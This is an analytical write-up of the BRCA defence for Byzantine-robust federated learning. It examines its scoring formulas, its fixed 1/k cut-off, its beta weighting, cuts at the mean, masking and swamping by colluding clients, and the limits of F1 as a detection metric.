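BRCA removes this dependence by standardising the errors. It also combines the two 2019 variants by dropping clients below the mean and then giving the rest graded weights. It ignores dataset size, so a client can't gain influence by claiming to have more data, but an honest client with a lot of data gets no extra weight for it.

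### From errors and losses to shares

In each round, the server calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clients' reconstruction errors, and converts each error $x_i$ into a standardised value $z_i = (x_i-\mu)/\sigma$. It does the same with the losses. A positive $z$ means worse than average on that test. The raw score on each test is

$$\left(e^{z_i}\right)^{-2} = e^{-2z_i}.$$

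This has the form of the 2019 penalty with $L=2$ and $e^{z_i}$ as the anomaly score. A client's raw score is 1 if its results are average, 7.39 if they are one standard deviation better than average, and 0.135 if they are one standard deviation worse.

The server then divides each raw score by the sum of all the raw scores on the same test. The results are the client's detection share $e_i$, from the reconstruction errors, and its verification share $f_i$, from the losses. Exponentiating a set of numbers and dividing by the total is the softmax function, which classifiers use to turn their outputs into probabilities; Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, give the standard definition. Because of the division, the mean has no effect on the shares:

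$$\frac{e^{-2(x_i-\mu)/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{-2(x_j-\mu)/\sigma}} = \frac{e^{-2x_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{-2x_j/\sigma}}$$

Only the division by $\sigma$ matters. It puts both tests on the same scale but also stretches small differences. If all the reconstruction errors in a round lie between 0.1000 and 0.1003, standardising spreads them out as much as errors between 1 and 1,000 with the same pattern. The shares are therefore just as uneven when a test detects nothing unusual as when it detects a real attacker.

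Zhai and colleagues define $E$, the set whose mean and $\sigma$ are used to calculate the detection score, as the set of detection scores. This is circular, because the server would need the scores to calculate them. The formula makes sense if $E$ instead contains the reconstruction errors, just as the corresponding set for the verification score contains the losses.

The BRCA paper also calls $\sigma$ the variance, but $\sigma$ is almost certainly the standard deviation. The paper makes the same mistake when describing its noise attack, where it writes the distribution as $N(0, g^2)$ and calls $g$ the variance. Dividing by the variance would bring back the dependence on units and make one test sharper than the other for no good reason.

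Another problem is that the web edition of the journal version omits the power of −2 from the detection score. Taken literally, the printed formula would give the most unusual updates the highest credibility. This is probably a typesetting error, because the web edition keeps the power in the verification score and the preprint includes it in both scores.

### Why the cut-off is always 1/k

The server mixes the two shares into one credibility score,

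$$r_i = \beta e_i + (1-\beta) f_i,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It sets $r_i$ to zero for every client below the mean of the round and divides the remaining scores by their sum.

The mean is the same in every round. Each set of shares sums to 1, so for $k$ clients

$$\sum_{i=1}^k r_i = \beta\sum_i e_i + (1-\beta)\sum_i f_i = \beta + (1-\beta) = 1,$$

and the mean is $1/k$. With the 10 clients per round that Zhai and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the cut-off is 0.1. With their 30 clients per round for MNIST, it is 0.033. The server doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many attackers there are. The Byzantine attack rate does appear among the algorithm's inputs, but the pseudocode uses it only to decide which of the simulated clients to corrupt.

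Now suppose that eight honest clients have a loss of 1 and two attackers have a loss of 100. The mean is 20.8 and the standard deviation is 39.6, which gives:

| | Loss | $z$ | Raw score | Share | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | 1 | −0.5 | 2.72 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Each attacker | 100 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0 |

If the reconstruction errors follow the same pattern, the credibility scores equal these shares for any $\beta$. All eight honest clients score above 0.1 and receive equal weight.

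When eight clients share one loss and two share a higher one, $z$ is always −0.5 for the eight and 2 for the two, whether the attackers' loss is 1.01, 100 or a million. An attacker therefore gains nothing from a more extreme loss. But the scores separate this cleanly only because the honest clients in this example have identical losses, and real clients' losses differ.

Because each client's share depends on the other clients' scores, the fixed cut-off of $1/k$ does not set a fixed standard of quality. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one client is below the mean, so BRCA drops at least one client in practically every round, even when all the clients are honest.

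BRCA always drops a client with exactly average results on both tests, again unless all clients tie. The curve $e^{-2z}$ lies above the straight line $1-2z$ everywhere except at $z=0$. Since the average of $z$ over the clients is zero, the average raw score must be more than 1. The average client's raw score is exactly 1, so its share on each test is less than $1/k$. A raw score can rise far above 1 but can't fall below zero, so good results raise the mean more than equally bad results lower it.

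An absolute standard avoids this because every client can meet it in the same round. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) proposes BANT, a defence in which the server tests whether each update reduces the loss on a small dataset that the server holds. Updates that reduce the loss get weight in proportion to the reduction, and the others get none.

### What β decides

Subtracting the cut-off from the credibility score shows when $\beta$ matters:

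$$r_i - \frac1k = \beta\left(e_i-\frac1k\right) + (1-\beta)\left(f_i - \frac1k\right)$$

$\beta$ affects whether a client is kept only when one of its shares is above $1/k$ and the other is below. A client is kept for any $\beta$ if both shares are above $1/k$, and excluded for any $\beta$ if both are below. If one share is exactly $1/k$, the other determines whether the client is kept.

Suppose that one of ten clients has a detection share of 0.02 and a verification share of 0.16. Its update looks unusual to the autoencoder, but its model does well on its own data. The client survives if

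$$0.02\beta + 0.16(1-\beta) \ge 0.1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \beta \le \frac{0.06}{0.14} \approx 0.43.$$

The server keeps this client when $\beta=0.4$, which gives it a score of 0.104, but drops it when $\beta=0.5$, which lowers the score to 0.09. The client could be honest with rare data, or an attacker that chose its shared sample to suit its model. A client with the two shares swapped needs a $\beta$ of at least 0.57 to stay. That client could be honest with data that is hard to learn, or an attacker that left the last convolutional layer alone and altered the others. If $\beta$ is between 0.43 and 0.57, the server drops both.

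The next table shows a whole round with four honest clients, A to D, and an attacker. D has unusual weights but the lowest loss. With five clients, the cut-off is 0.2.

| Client | Error | Loss | Detection share | Verification share | Final weight, β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.459 | 0.270 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
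| C | 2 | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.508 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Attacker | 10 | 5.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker scores badly on both tests, so the server drops it at all three settings of $\beta$. The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how much the honest clients contribute. D supplies more than half of the new model at 0.25 and nothing at 0.75. At 0.5, B's score of 0.197 is below the cut-off, so B contributes nothing.

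The preprint and the journal version both list $\beta$ among the algorithm's inputs, but neither gives its value, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to guess it. Both also omit the values of $\alpha$, the factor for mixing in the old model, and $d$, the fraction of clients that the server sets aside before fine-tuning the autoencoder. Zhai and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes with $\beta$, so the experiments don't show how much each test contributes to BRCA's final accuracy.

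Molodtsov and colleagues criticise defences that discard low-scoring clients because these defences are very sensitive to the threshold. BRCA has no threshold to set, but $\beta$ creates much the same problem, as the narrow gap between 0.4 and 0.5 in the first example shows.

Other defences that combine several measurements also have to choose how to weight them. *FedEDAuth* (2026), on detecting counterfeit chips, adds up three weighted measures of suspicion and leaves the practitioner to set the weights according to the data and the expected attack. In its own experiments, the highest weight went to the measure that had worked best against the attack under test, but a server facing an unknown attack can't choose weights this way. *GuardFed* (2025) combines a deviation index and a fairness index into one trust score, with a tunable parameter for the influence of fairness.

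*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns how to combine its measurements of each update, so a number like $\beta$ doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The system takes six measurements, including reconstruction error, and combines them with an attention module and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. How well this works depends on whether the controller was trained on attacks like those it will face.

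### Adding the scores or requiring both

BRCA adds the two shares, so a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on the other. With ten clients and $\beta=0.5$, BRCA keeps a client with a verification share of 0.2 even if its detection share is zero. The obvious alternative is to keep only clients that pass both tests.

In the table above, a rule that required both shares to reach 0.2 would keep only A. A rule that required only one to reach 0.2 would keep all four honest clients and drop the attacker. The second rule drops the attacker only because the attacker fails both tests. Suppose honest clients pass each test 90% of the time, attackers pass each 30% of the time, and the two results are independent. Requiring both passes keeps 81% of honest clients and 9% of attackers, while requiring only one keeps 99% of honest clients and 51% of attackers. BRCA's weighted sum lies between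 these rules.

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) takes the strict option. Its defence, SignGuard, averages only the updates that pass two filters. One keeps updates whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median. The other groups updates by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries and keeps the largest group.

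The SignGuard test used 50 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, all with the same mix of data. Against an attack called "Little is Enough", which shifts each coordinate slightly away from the mean, SignGuard kept 95% of honest updates and no malicious ones. Against unmagnified sign flipping, it kept only 69% of honest updates and 39% of malicious ones. Clients must pass both a length filter and a sign filter, but the length filter can't catch this attack, and the sign filter couldn't detect much because about half the entries in that network are positive anyway.

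Researchers who combine classifiers similarly choose between adding and multiplying their probabilities. Multiplying is stricter because, as *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) points out, one low score practically eliminates a candidate. The BRCA client with shares of 0.02 and 0.16 has a product of 0.0032, less than a third of the 0.01 for a client with 0.1 on both tests. Its weighted sum at $\beta=0.5$ is only 10% lower than the other client's.

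The evidence on whether addition or multiplication works better is mixed. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites a comparison in which addition did best, which the researchers who ran it attributed to addition being less sensitive to errors in individual scores. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (Cicconet, 2013) mentions one case where multiplication worked better, recognising guitar chords from sound and video, and one where addition did, verifying identity from faces and voices.

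BRCA has a good reason to add its two scores, because a sum tolerates errors in either one. Its autoencoder is unreliable in the early rounds, so requiring clients to pass both tests would exclude honest ones by mistake. However, the comparisons that show this tolerance involve classifiers that err by accident, whereas an attacker causes errors on purpose. In BRCA, an attacker can raise its verification share by choosing its own test data, and the higher share can then offset a low autoencoder score for a suspicious update. The weighted sum therefore suits a server where malfunctioning clients are the main concern, but is risky against deliberate attackers.

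### From credibility to the new global model

After the cut, the server combines the surviving clients' models with the old global model:

$$W^{t+1} = \alpha W^t + (1-\alpha)\sum_i r_i w_i, \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

Zhai and colleagues justify the factor $\alpha$ by citing research on momentum, which helps training resist Byzantine attacks. But since the final scores $r_i$ sum to 1, the equation is the same as

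$$W^{t+1} = W^t + (1-\alpha)\sum_i r_i\,(w_i - W^t),$$

which is an ordinary averaging step made shorter. With $\alpha=0.5$, the model moves half as far. An attacker that survives the cut does half the damage in that round, and the honest clients also make half the progress.

Momentum normally means that earlier steps still influence the current one, but this equation has no term for earlier steps. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a scheme in which each client sends the server a running average of its own gradients. If each round combines 90% of the old average with 10% of the new gradient, the standard deviation of independent noise eventually falls to about 23% of its original size. Honest updates then differ less by chance, which makes attackers easier to spot. BRCA applies $\alpha$ after scoring, so it can't help with detection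 in this way.

The round ends with the unified update on the shared data of the clients that the server kept. For each of these clients in turn, the server takes one gradient step:

$$W^{t+1} \leftarrow W^{t+1} - \eta_{\text{server}} \nabla \ell(D_i^s, W^{t+1})$$

It repeats the whole pass $E_{\text{server}}$ times, and the result is the new global model.

This step addresses label skew more than attacks. Zhai and colleagues argue that averaging models from clients with different classes leaves the averaged model without a consistent objective. The pooled samples cover more classes than any single client's data, so training on them should give the model a common direction. The gain in accuracy is indeed largest when each client has only one class.

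Zhao and colleagues earlier used a similar idea, distributing a small common dataset to all the clients. When they shared 5% of the data this way, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30%. In BRCA, the clients instead send samples to the server.

Wrongly excluding a client does more harm with the unified update, because the server leaves out the client's shared data as well as its model. If no remaining client holds a class, that class disappears from both stages of the round.

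The order of the steps may matter too. The pseudocode goes through the clients one at a time, so if each has a single class, every step pushes the model towards that client's class, and the final push is towards the last client's class. Mixing the samples before training would avoid this.

It is also unclear how much of the final model comes from this stage. For CIFAR-10, the preprint sets $E_{\text{server}}$ to 1 and the journal version sets it to 10. With eight surviving clients, the pseudocode gives 8 server steps per round with the preprint's setting and 80 with the journal's.

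## When a cut at the mean separates attackers from honest clients

BRCA excludes every client whose credibility is below the round's mean, and several other detectors exclude every client whose reconstruction error is above the mean. The cut is perfect when every honest client scores better than the mean and every attacker scores worse. Whether this happens depends on how much the honest clients' scores vary, how much worse the attackers score, and how many attackers there are.

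### Where the rule comes from

The rule predates its use in federated learning. *FREPD* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2021) traces it to AI², a security system that Veeramachaneni and colleagues described in 2016.

The 2019 version of hard exclusion, from Li and colleagues, allowed a cut at either the mean or the median. Their experiments used the mean, with 20 clients in each round, 30% of them abnormal. A cut at the median drops about half of the clients however many attackers there are, while a cut at the mean drops only those with above-average error, and their number depends on the scores. If eight clients have an error of 1 and two have an error of 100, the mean is 20.8 and the server drops two clients. If the counts are reversed, the mean is 80.2 and it drops eight.

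In 2020, Li and colleagues set the threshold at the mean reconstruction error. This rule is simpler than the 2019 one but otherwise the same, because a client's 2019 anomaly score is above the mean exactly when its error is.

FedCVAE, a 2021 method also led by Gu, keeps this threshold but changes the detector. The server subtracts the geometric median from a sample of each client's weights and feeds the result and the round number to an autoencoder. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues explain in *FedCAM* (2024) that this autoencoder needs no training beforehand. Weights near the geometric median give inputs near zero, which produce almost no error, while weights far from it produce large errors.

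FedCAM examines how each client's model behaves instead of examining its weights. The server runs 100 test images through each model, records how one hidden layer responds, and subtracts the geometric median of the responses. An autoencoder then reconstructs what is left, and the server drops every client whose reconstruction error is above the mean. Bellafqira and colleagues chose the geometric median because outliers have little effect on it, so it is odd that they set the threshold at the mean, which outliers affect strongly. They tested FedCAM only on clients with the same mix of digits. Honest clients' errors are probably closest together in that case, which makes it the easiest test of the rule.

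Gu and colleagues call the mean a "naive" threshold that may misclassify updates. In their tests with 30% backdoor attackers, Li and colleagues' 2020 detector missed some malicious updates and the backdoor worked. Gu and colleagues' method, FREPD, therefore adds a second filter. It assumes the first five rounds are free of attackers, fits a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors from those rounds, and later keeps only updates whose errors are likely under that distribution. Gu and colleagues describe these updates as having a higher probability than 90% of the updates. Taken literally, this would keep at most a tenth of the clients, so they probably mean something looser.

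FREPD applies the mean cut first, so its second filter can remove attackers that passed the cut but can't restore honest clients that the cut excluded.

### The case for the mean

The rule's main advantage is that the server doesn't have to know how many attackers there are. Li and colleagues criticised Krum and the trimmed mean in 2019 for requiring this number, which a server can't know in advance. Some recent defences still require it. *SABRE-FL* (2025) describes a detector that removes the $m$ clients with the highest anomaly scores, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients. This avoids tuning a threshold by hand, but the server has to choose $m$ instead.

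Even a server that knows the overall proportion of attackers doesn't know how many are in a given round, because it selects clients at random. *DROP* (2025) gives an example in which 40% of all clients are malicious and the server selects 20, so it should expect eight attackers. If the federation is large, only about 18% of rounds have exactly eight. A server that always removed eight clients would keep an attacker in the 40% of rounds that have more than eight and drop an honest client in the 42% that have fewer, even if it ranked the clients perfectly. A cut at the mean could be right every time if the two groups' scores are far enough apart.

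A fixed threshold has a similar problem. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) explains that a threshold, or even a sensible range for it, is hard to choose when the server knows neither the fraction of attackers nor how skewed the data is. The server can instead remove a fixed share of clients, such as half, but this assumes that most of the selected clients are honest. In the example from *DROP*, attackers are a majority in about 13% of rounds.

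The mean also adapts as training changes the size of the errors. Suppose four clients have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 8. The mean is 3, so the server drops only the client with an error of 8. If all four errors are ten times as large in a later round, the mean is 30 and the server still drops only that client, whereas a fixed threshold of 3 would exclude all four.

Li and colleagues also argued in 2020 that attackers can't know the threshold when they decide what to send, because the server can calculate the mean only after it has received all the updates.

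### How much worse than average an honest client can be

The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, but that number still affects where the cut falls. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clients in a round are attackers. Let $\bar r_H$ be the honest clients' average credibility, $\bar r_B$ the attackers' average, and $G = \bar r_H - \bar r_B$ the gap between them. The mean of the round is

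$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\bar r_H + \varepsilon\,\bar r_B = \bar r_H - \varepsilon G.$$

An honest client therefore passes only if its credibility is no more than $\varepsilon G$ below the honest average. The same cut-off equals $\bar r_B + (1-\varepsilon)G$, so an attacker passes only if it scores at least $(1-\varepsilon)G$ above the attackers' average. When 20% of clients are attackers, an honest client can score up to a fifth of the gap below its group's average and still pass, while an attacker must score at least four fifths of the gap above its own group's average.

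The same calculation applies to reconstruction errors and losses, where lower is better. An honest client then survives if it is no more than $\varepsilon G$ above the honest average. Suppose honest clients have errors between 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The table shows the cut-off for strong attackers, whose average error is 12, and for weaker ones, whose average is 5:

| Share of attackers | Cut-off with strong attackers | Cut-off with weaker attackers |
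|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.15 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 2.9 |

When the attackers are strong and make up at least 10% of the clients, the server keeps every honest client. In the other cases, it drops the honest clients with the highest errors. The rule is therefore safest for honest clients when there are many attackers and their updates are obviously bad. Most experiments resemble this case. Zhai and colleagues used 20% attackers, and Gu and colleagues and Bellafqira and colleagues used up to 30%. A real system might have no attackers most of the time, and the server would then drop every honest client that is worse than average.

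Even when a system is under attack, some rounds include no attackers. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, about one round in nine contains only honest clients. In those rounds, the server still drops at least one client unless all ten scores are equal.

BRCA has a further limit because its credibility scores always add up to 1. Even if the attackers score zero, the $(1-\varepsilon)k$ honest clients can have an average of at most

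$$\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)k}.$$

The cut-off is $1/k$, which is $1-\varepsilon$ times this figure. If 20% of clients are attackers, an honest client must score at least 80% of the honest average to be kept, however low the attackers score.

This is a demanding standard because BRCA's scores fall exponentially as losses rise. Consider a round in which seven honest clients have a loss of 1, two attackers have a loss of 100, and an eighth honest client has a higher loss because its data is harder to learn. If the server compared the losses directly with their mean, it would keep the eighth client up to a loss of 23. With BRCA's conversion, using only the losses, the server would keep it at a loss of 5 but exclude it at a loss of 6, even though a loss of 6 is far closer to the other honest clients' losses than to the attackers'.

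### A round with no attackers

BRCA's conversion has its greatest effect when there is nobody to catch. Suppose ten honest clients have losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, and the server uses only this one test. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.287. Since the raw score is $e^{-2z}$, every extra 0.1 of loss multiplies it by

$$e^{-2\times 0.1/0.287} \approx 0.50.$$

The shares are therefore about a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. The cut-off for ten clients is 0.1, so the server keeps only the first three. After it rescales their scores, the best client has 57% of the weight, the second 29% and the third 14%. A direct cut at the mean loss would have kept five clients.

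The seven excluded clients are honest. Because BRCA standardises the losses, it would exclude the same seven if the losses ranged from 0.9500 to 0.9509 in equal steps. The new model could mostly reflect what the clients with the easiest data learned.

The result is even more extreme if the server divides by the variance, as a literal reading of Zhai and colleagues' text requires. The best client then gets a share of 0.91 and the next gets 0.08, so the cut keeps only the best client.

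A calculation for a large number of clients shows that the ten-client example isn't a fluke. Suppose the losses follow a normal distribution, so that $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average raw score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2z}\right] = e^{2},$$

and a client survives only if

$$e^{-2z} \ge e^{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad z \le -1.$$

A client stays in only if it is a full standard deviation better than average. About 16% of clients are, so the server excludes 84%. The cut is this severe because of the power of −2. With a power of −1, a client would have to be half a standard deviation better than average, and the server would exclude 69%. If the server cut directly at the mean loss, it would exclude 50%.

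These percentages overstate the effect of the cut itself. In the normal case, the 16% of clients that pass the cut hold 84% of the total credibility before the server excludes anyone. In the ten-client example, the three that pass hold 88%. Most of the concentration comes from the exponential conversion, so a server that used the same scores but kept every client would still rely mainly on a few of them.

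These figures are derived from BRCA's formula, not measured, and they use one score where BRCA mixes two. If the two tests give every client the same standardised value, the figures stay the same. If the two sets of values are independent and normally distributed, and the tests have equal weight, the server excludes about 81% of a large group. Real scores are unlikely to follow a normal distribution exactly. A few clients with unusually high losses would also change the result, because they increase the standard deviation and so bring the other clients' scores closer together.

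### How one extreme attacker hides the others

A few extreme values can distort the standard used to detect them. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, distinguish masking, in which outliers distort the standard so much that it no longer detects them, from swamping, in which they make good data look like outliers.

Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate masking with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1 by mistake, the mean rises from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations above the new mean, so a common rule that flags values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean would not flag it.

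In small groups, such a rule may be unable to flag anything. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, noticed this in data on computer disks arranged in groups of 14. In more than 45,000 groups, no disk was ever more than 3.474 standard deviations from its group's mean. They proved that if $k$ of $n$ values are outliers, the standardised values can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}.$$

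The proof treats all the outliers as equally extreme, and the formula can fail when one is much more extreme than the rest. For one outlier among 14, the formula gives a limit of 3.474 standard deviations, which explains the disks. For ten clients, the limit is 2.85 with one attacker and 1.90 with two equal ones. A threshold of 2.5 could therefore catch a lone attacker but never two identical ones.

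A cut at the mean doesn't have this weakness, because the server excludes any client whose error is above the mean. In the length example, 63.1 is above the mean of 17.65 and the four good values are below it. If several attackers have the same error, and it is higher than every honest client's, they are all above the mean, however many there are, so they can't mask one another.

Masking becomes possible when one attacker is much worse than the others. Suppose seven honest clients have a loss of 1, two moderate attackers have a loss of 10, and one extreme attacker has a loss of 1,000. The mean loss is 102.7. A server that excludes clients above the mean drops the extreme attacker and keeps both moderate ones. They also pass after BRCA's conversion, again using only the losses:

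| | Loss | z | Raw score | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | 1 | −0.34 | 1.97 | 0.113 |
| Each moderate attacker | 10 | −0.31 | 1.86 | 0.106 |
| Extreme attacker | 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.002 | 0 |

The average raw score is 1.75, so the moderate attackers' 1.86 passes the cut. Together they have 21% of the weight in the new model, slightly more than the 20% they would have if the server weighted all ten clients equally. Without the extreme attacker, the mean loss would be 3, and the server would drop both moderate attackers with either method.

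BRCA's cut-off is always $1/k$, so the extreme loss can't move it as it would move a direct cut. But the extreme loss increases the standard deviation to 299, so losses of 1 and 10 differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the moderate attackers and honest clients get almost the same score.

BRCA's strictness makes masking harder. To protect the two moderate attackers, the extreme one needs a loss of about 450 with BRCA's conversion, compared with 73 with a direct cut at the mean. But a loss can be far larger than that. In Zhai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the same-value attack raised the undefended global model's loss to around $10^{16}$. Large reconstruction errors are also easy to produce because they are squared distances. If the autoencoder's output misses one update by 32 times as much as another, the error is about 1,000 times as large.

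Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown value, the smallest proportion of the data that must be replaced to move an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean and standard deviation of $n$ values both have a breakdown value of $1/n$, because replacing one value is enough. The median has a breakdown value of about 50%, the highest possible. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) accordingly describes a detector that standardises scores with the median and the typical distance from it. Hallaji and colleagues still calculate FedNIA's threshold from the mean and standard deviation, and acknowledge that exceeding it doesn't prove a client is malicious.

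The mean has a breakdown value of zero, so one attacker with an extreme error can move the threshold as far as it likes. The server still excludes that attacker, because the client with the highest error is always above the mean unless all the errors are equal. Masking therefore requires at least two attackers, one of which must accept exclusion to protect the rest. The remaining attackers can do only as much harm as their moderate scores allow.

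The published experiments don't test for masking. Zhai et al., Gu et al. and Bellafqira et al. all used one kind of attack at one strength in each run, so the attackers probably had similar scores, which is the case where a cut at the mean works best.

### Whether an unknown threshold protects the server

Li and colleagues' argument about secrecy has some merit when the attacker is alone. If the threshold were fixed and public, the attacker could build a copy of the detector, try out different updates, and send the most harmful one that passes. Building a copy is realistic for the 2020 detector, because Li and colleagues train it on data they assume is public. When the threshold is the round's mean error, the attacker can't tune its update so precisely, because it doesn't know the other clients' errors.

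However, an attacker can often pass without knowing the exact threshold. With a direct cut at the mean, if all the attackers have the same error and it is no higher than the honest average, the mean is at least as high as their error, so they all pass. They can estimate the honest average by training normally on their own data and measuring the error of the result. This estimate is less reliable under label skew, when other clients' errors may be quite different, but attackers can aim for an error below their estimate.

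Attackers who cooperate can guarantee a high threshold. Errors and losses can't be negative, so if one of $k$ clients has an error of at least $k \times a$, the mean of the round is at least $a$, whatever the other clients send. In a round with ten clients, an attacker with an error of 100 ensures that every client with an error of 10 or less survives a direct cut. The attackers therefore don't have to predict the threshold. They only need two clients in the same round, one to send the extreme update and the other to benefit from it.

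In BRCA the cut-off is always $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of clients in the round, so an attacker that knows $k$ knows the exact credibility it needs. It doesn't know how its update will score against the other clients' updates, but it can overcome this by getting an extremely good score.

In the earlier example with ten honest clients, an attacker could replace the client with a loss of 1.4 and choose its shared data so that its loss is only 0.01. On the loss test alone, the attacker's share would then be 0.86. The best honest client has a loss of 0.5, and its share would be 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.1. The server would therefore exclude all nine honest clients and give the attacker the full weight. This is called swamping, where one client's exceptionally good score makes normal clients look bad. Cutting directly at the mean loss would be much less vulnerable, because a loss can't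 go below zero and so can't lower the mean very far. The mean loss in this example would be 0.81, so the four honest clients with losses from 0.5 to 0.8 would be kept.

BRCA's reconstruction errors limit the damage somewhat. If the two tests count equally, the honest client with a loss of 0.5 needs a detection share of at least 0.142 to stay in the round, so some honest clients might remain. But the attacker would stay in even with a detection share of zero, because its credibility would still be 0.43.

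## How many honest clients are excluded, and which ones

When there are no attackers, excluding clients whose reconstruction error is above the mean removes about half of the participants in every round, according to *FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025). Bellafqira and Coatrieux had used this rule themselves in *FedCAM*, but now object that it needlessly discards honest clients in such rounds and that a high mean can let attackers through.

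The rule excludes half of the honest clients if their errors are spread symmetrically around the mean. Reconstruction errors are squared distances, so they probably have a long upper tail, which raises the mean and leaves fewer clients above it. If they followed an exponential distribution, for example, 37% of clients would be above the mean. BRCA's conversion has the opposite effect, and would exclude 84% of clients if losses were normally distributed.

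### Measured rates with and without attackers

Ben Ghali and colleagues' defence, FedCLEAN (renamed FL-CLEANER in a later, extended version), scores clients with an autoencoder, as FedCAM does, but looks for a gap in the sorted errors instead of cutting at the mean. They tested it with 100 clients, 30 of them attackers, and picked half the clients at random in each round, so a typical round had 35 honest clients and 15 attackers.

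The data came from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each dataset was divided among the clients in two ways. One split gave clients random, moderately unequal shares of every class. The other gave each client only two classes and very unequal numbers of images. The paper's formula gives the first client 686 images and the hundredth 39.

The attacks were milder than those of Zhai and colleagues. Attackers flipped the sign of their update without magnifying it, added noise of scale 0.1, or sent 0.01 in every coordinate, where Zhai and colleagues used 5. A fourth attack multiplied an honestly trained update by 10.

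FL-CLEANER caught every attacker in all of these tests and dropped no honest clients. Without attackers, it dropped less than 1% of honest clients, or fewer than one every two rounds. Removing half of the participants would drop 25 per round. FedCVAE and FedCAM both cut at the mean, but Ben Ghali and colleagues show the two methods' measured rates only in charts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off, because FL-CLEANER also trains its autoencoder differently. Ben Ghali and colleagues say that under FedCAM's training, honest clients with the most unusual data often get errors similar to the attackers'. No cut-off could separate the two groups in that case, so some of the improvement must come from the better scores.

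### What F1 leaves out

In 2020, Li and colleagues measured their detector, which cuts at the mean, by its F1 score. If $T$ is the number of attackers the server catches, $F$ the number of honest clients it drops and $M$ the number of attackers it misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T+F+M}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. They reported these scores for two image datasets and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, with one client for each writer:

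| Attack | MNIST | FEMNIST | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Sign flipping | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Additive noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every round had 100 clients. In the backdoor tests, 30 of them were attackers on FEMNIST and Sentiment140, and 20 on MNIST. If the server caught all 30 attackers on FEMNIST, a score of 0.87 means that $60/(60+F)=0.87$, where $F$ is the number of honest clients it excluded. It therefore excluded about 9 of the 70 honest clients, a false exclusion rate of 13%. Under the same assumption, the score of 0.93 on Sentiment140 means it excluded four or five honest clients.

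But the same 0.87 could mean that the server dropped no honest clients and missed 7 of the 30 attackers. F1 can't distinguish these two failures. Li and colleagues don't say whether they counted attackers or honest clients as the class to detect. If they counted honest clients, and the server caught every attacker, 0.87 means it dropped 16 of the 70 honest ones, or 23%.

F1 also depends heavily on the number of attackers, because the formula leaves out honest clients that the server correctly keeps. If a server catches every attacker and drops 13% of the honest clients, its F1 among 100 clients is 0.94 with 50 attackers, 0.87 with 30, 0.63 with 10 and 0.13 with one. A test with many attackers therefore makes false exclusions look unimportant. It also favors a mean cut-off, because many low scores from attackers pull the mean down and honest clients are then less likely to fall below it.

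When there are no attackers, F1 is almost uninformative. $T$ and $M$ are both zero, so F1 is 0 whether the server drops one honest client or all of them. If it drops none, the formula gives 0/0. Counting honest clients as the class to detect avoids these problems, but a server that drops half of them still gets 0.67, which makes its performance look better than it is. The false exclusion rate is easier to interpret because it means the same thing with any number of attackers.

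Precision, the share of excluded clients that are attackers, needs a similar conversion. If 20 of 100 clients are attackers, the server can catch at most 20, so at the precision of 0.80 reported in *TinyGuard*, it excludes at most 5 of the 80 honest clients, or 6%. Precision was 0.01 higher under extreme label skew. That difference is too small to support *TinyGuard*'s suggestion that attackers become easier to distinguish when honest updates vary more, but skew did little harm in this test. With Shrestha and Joshi's peer-relative screen, by contrast, the false exclusion rate more than doubled between moderate and severe skew.

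### How much accuracy the exclusions cost

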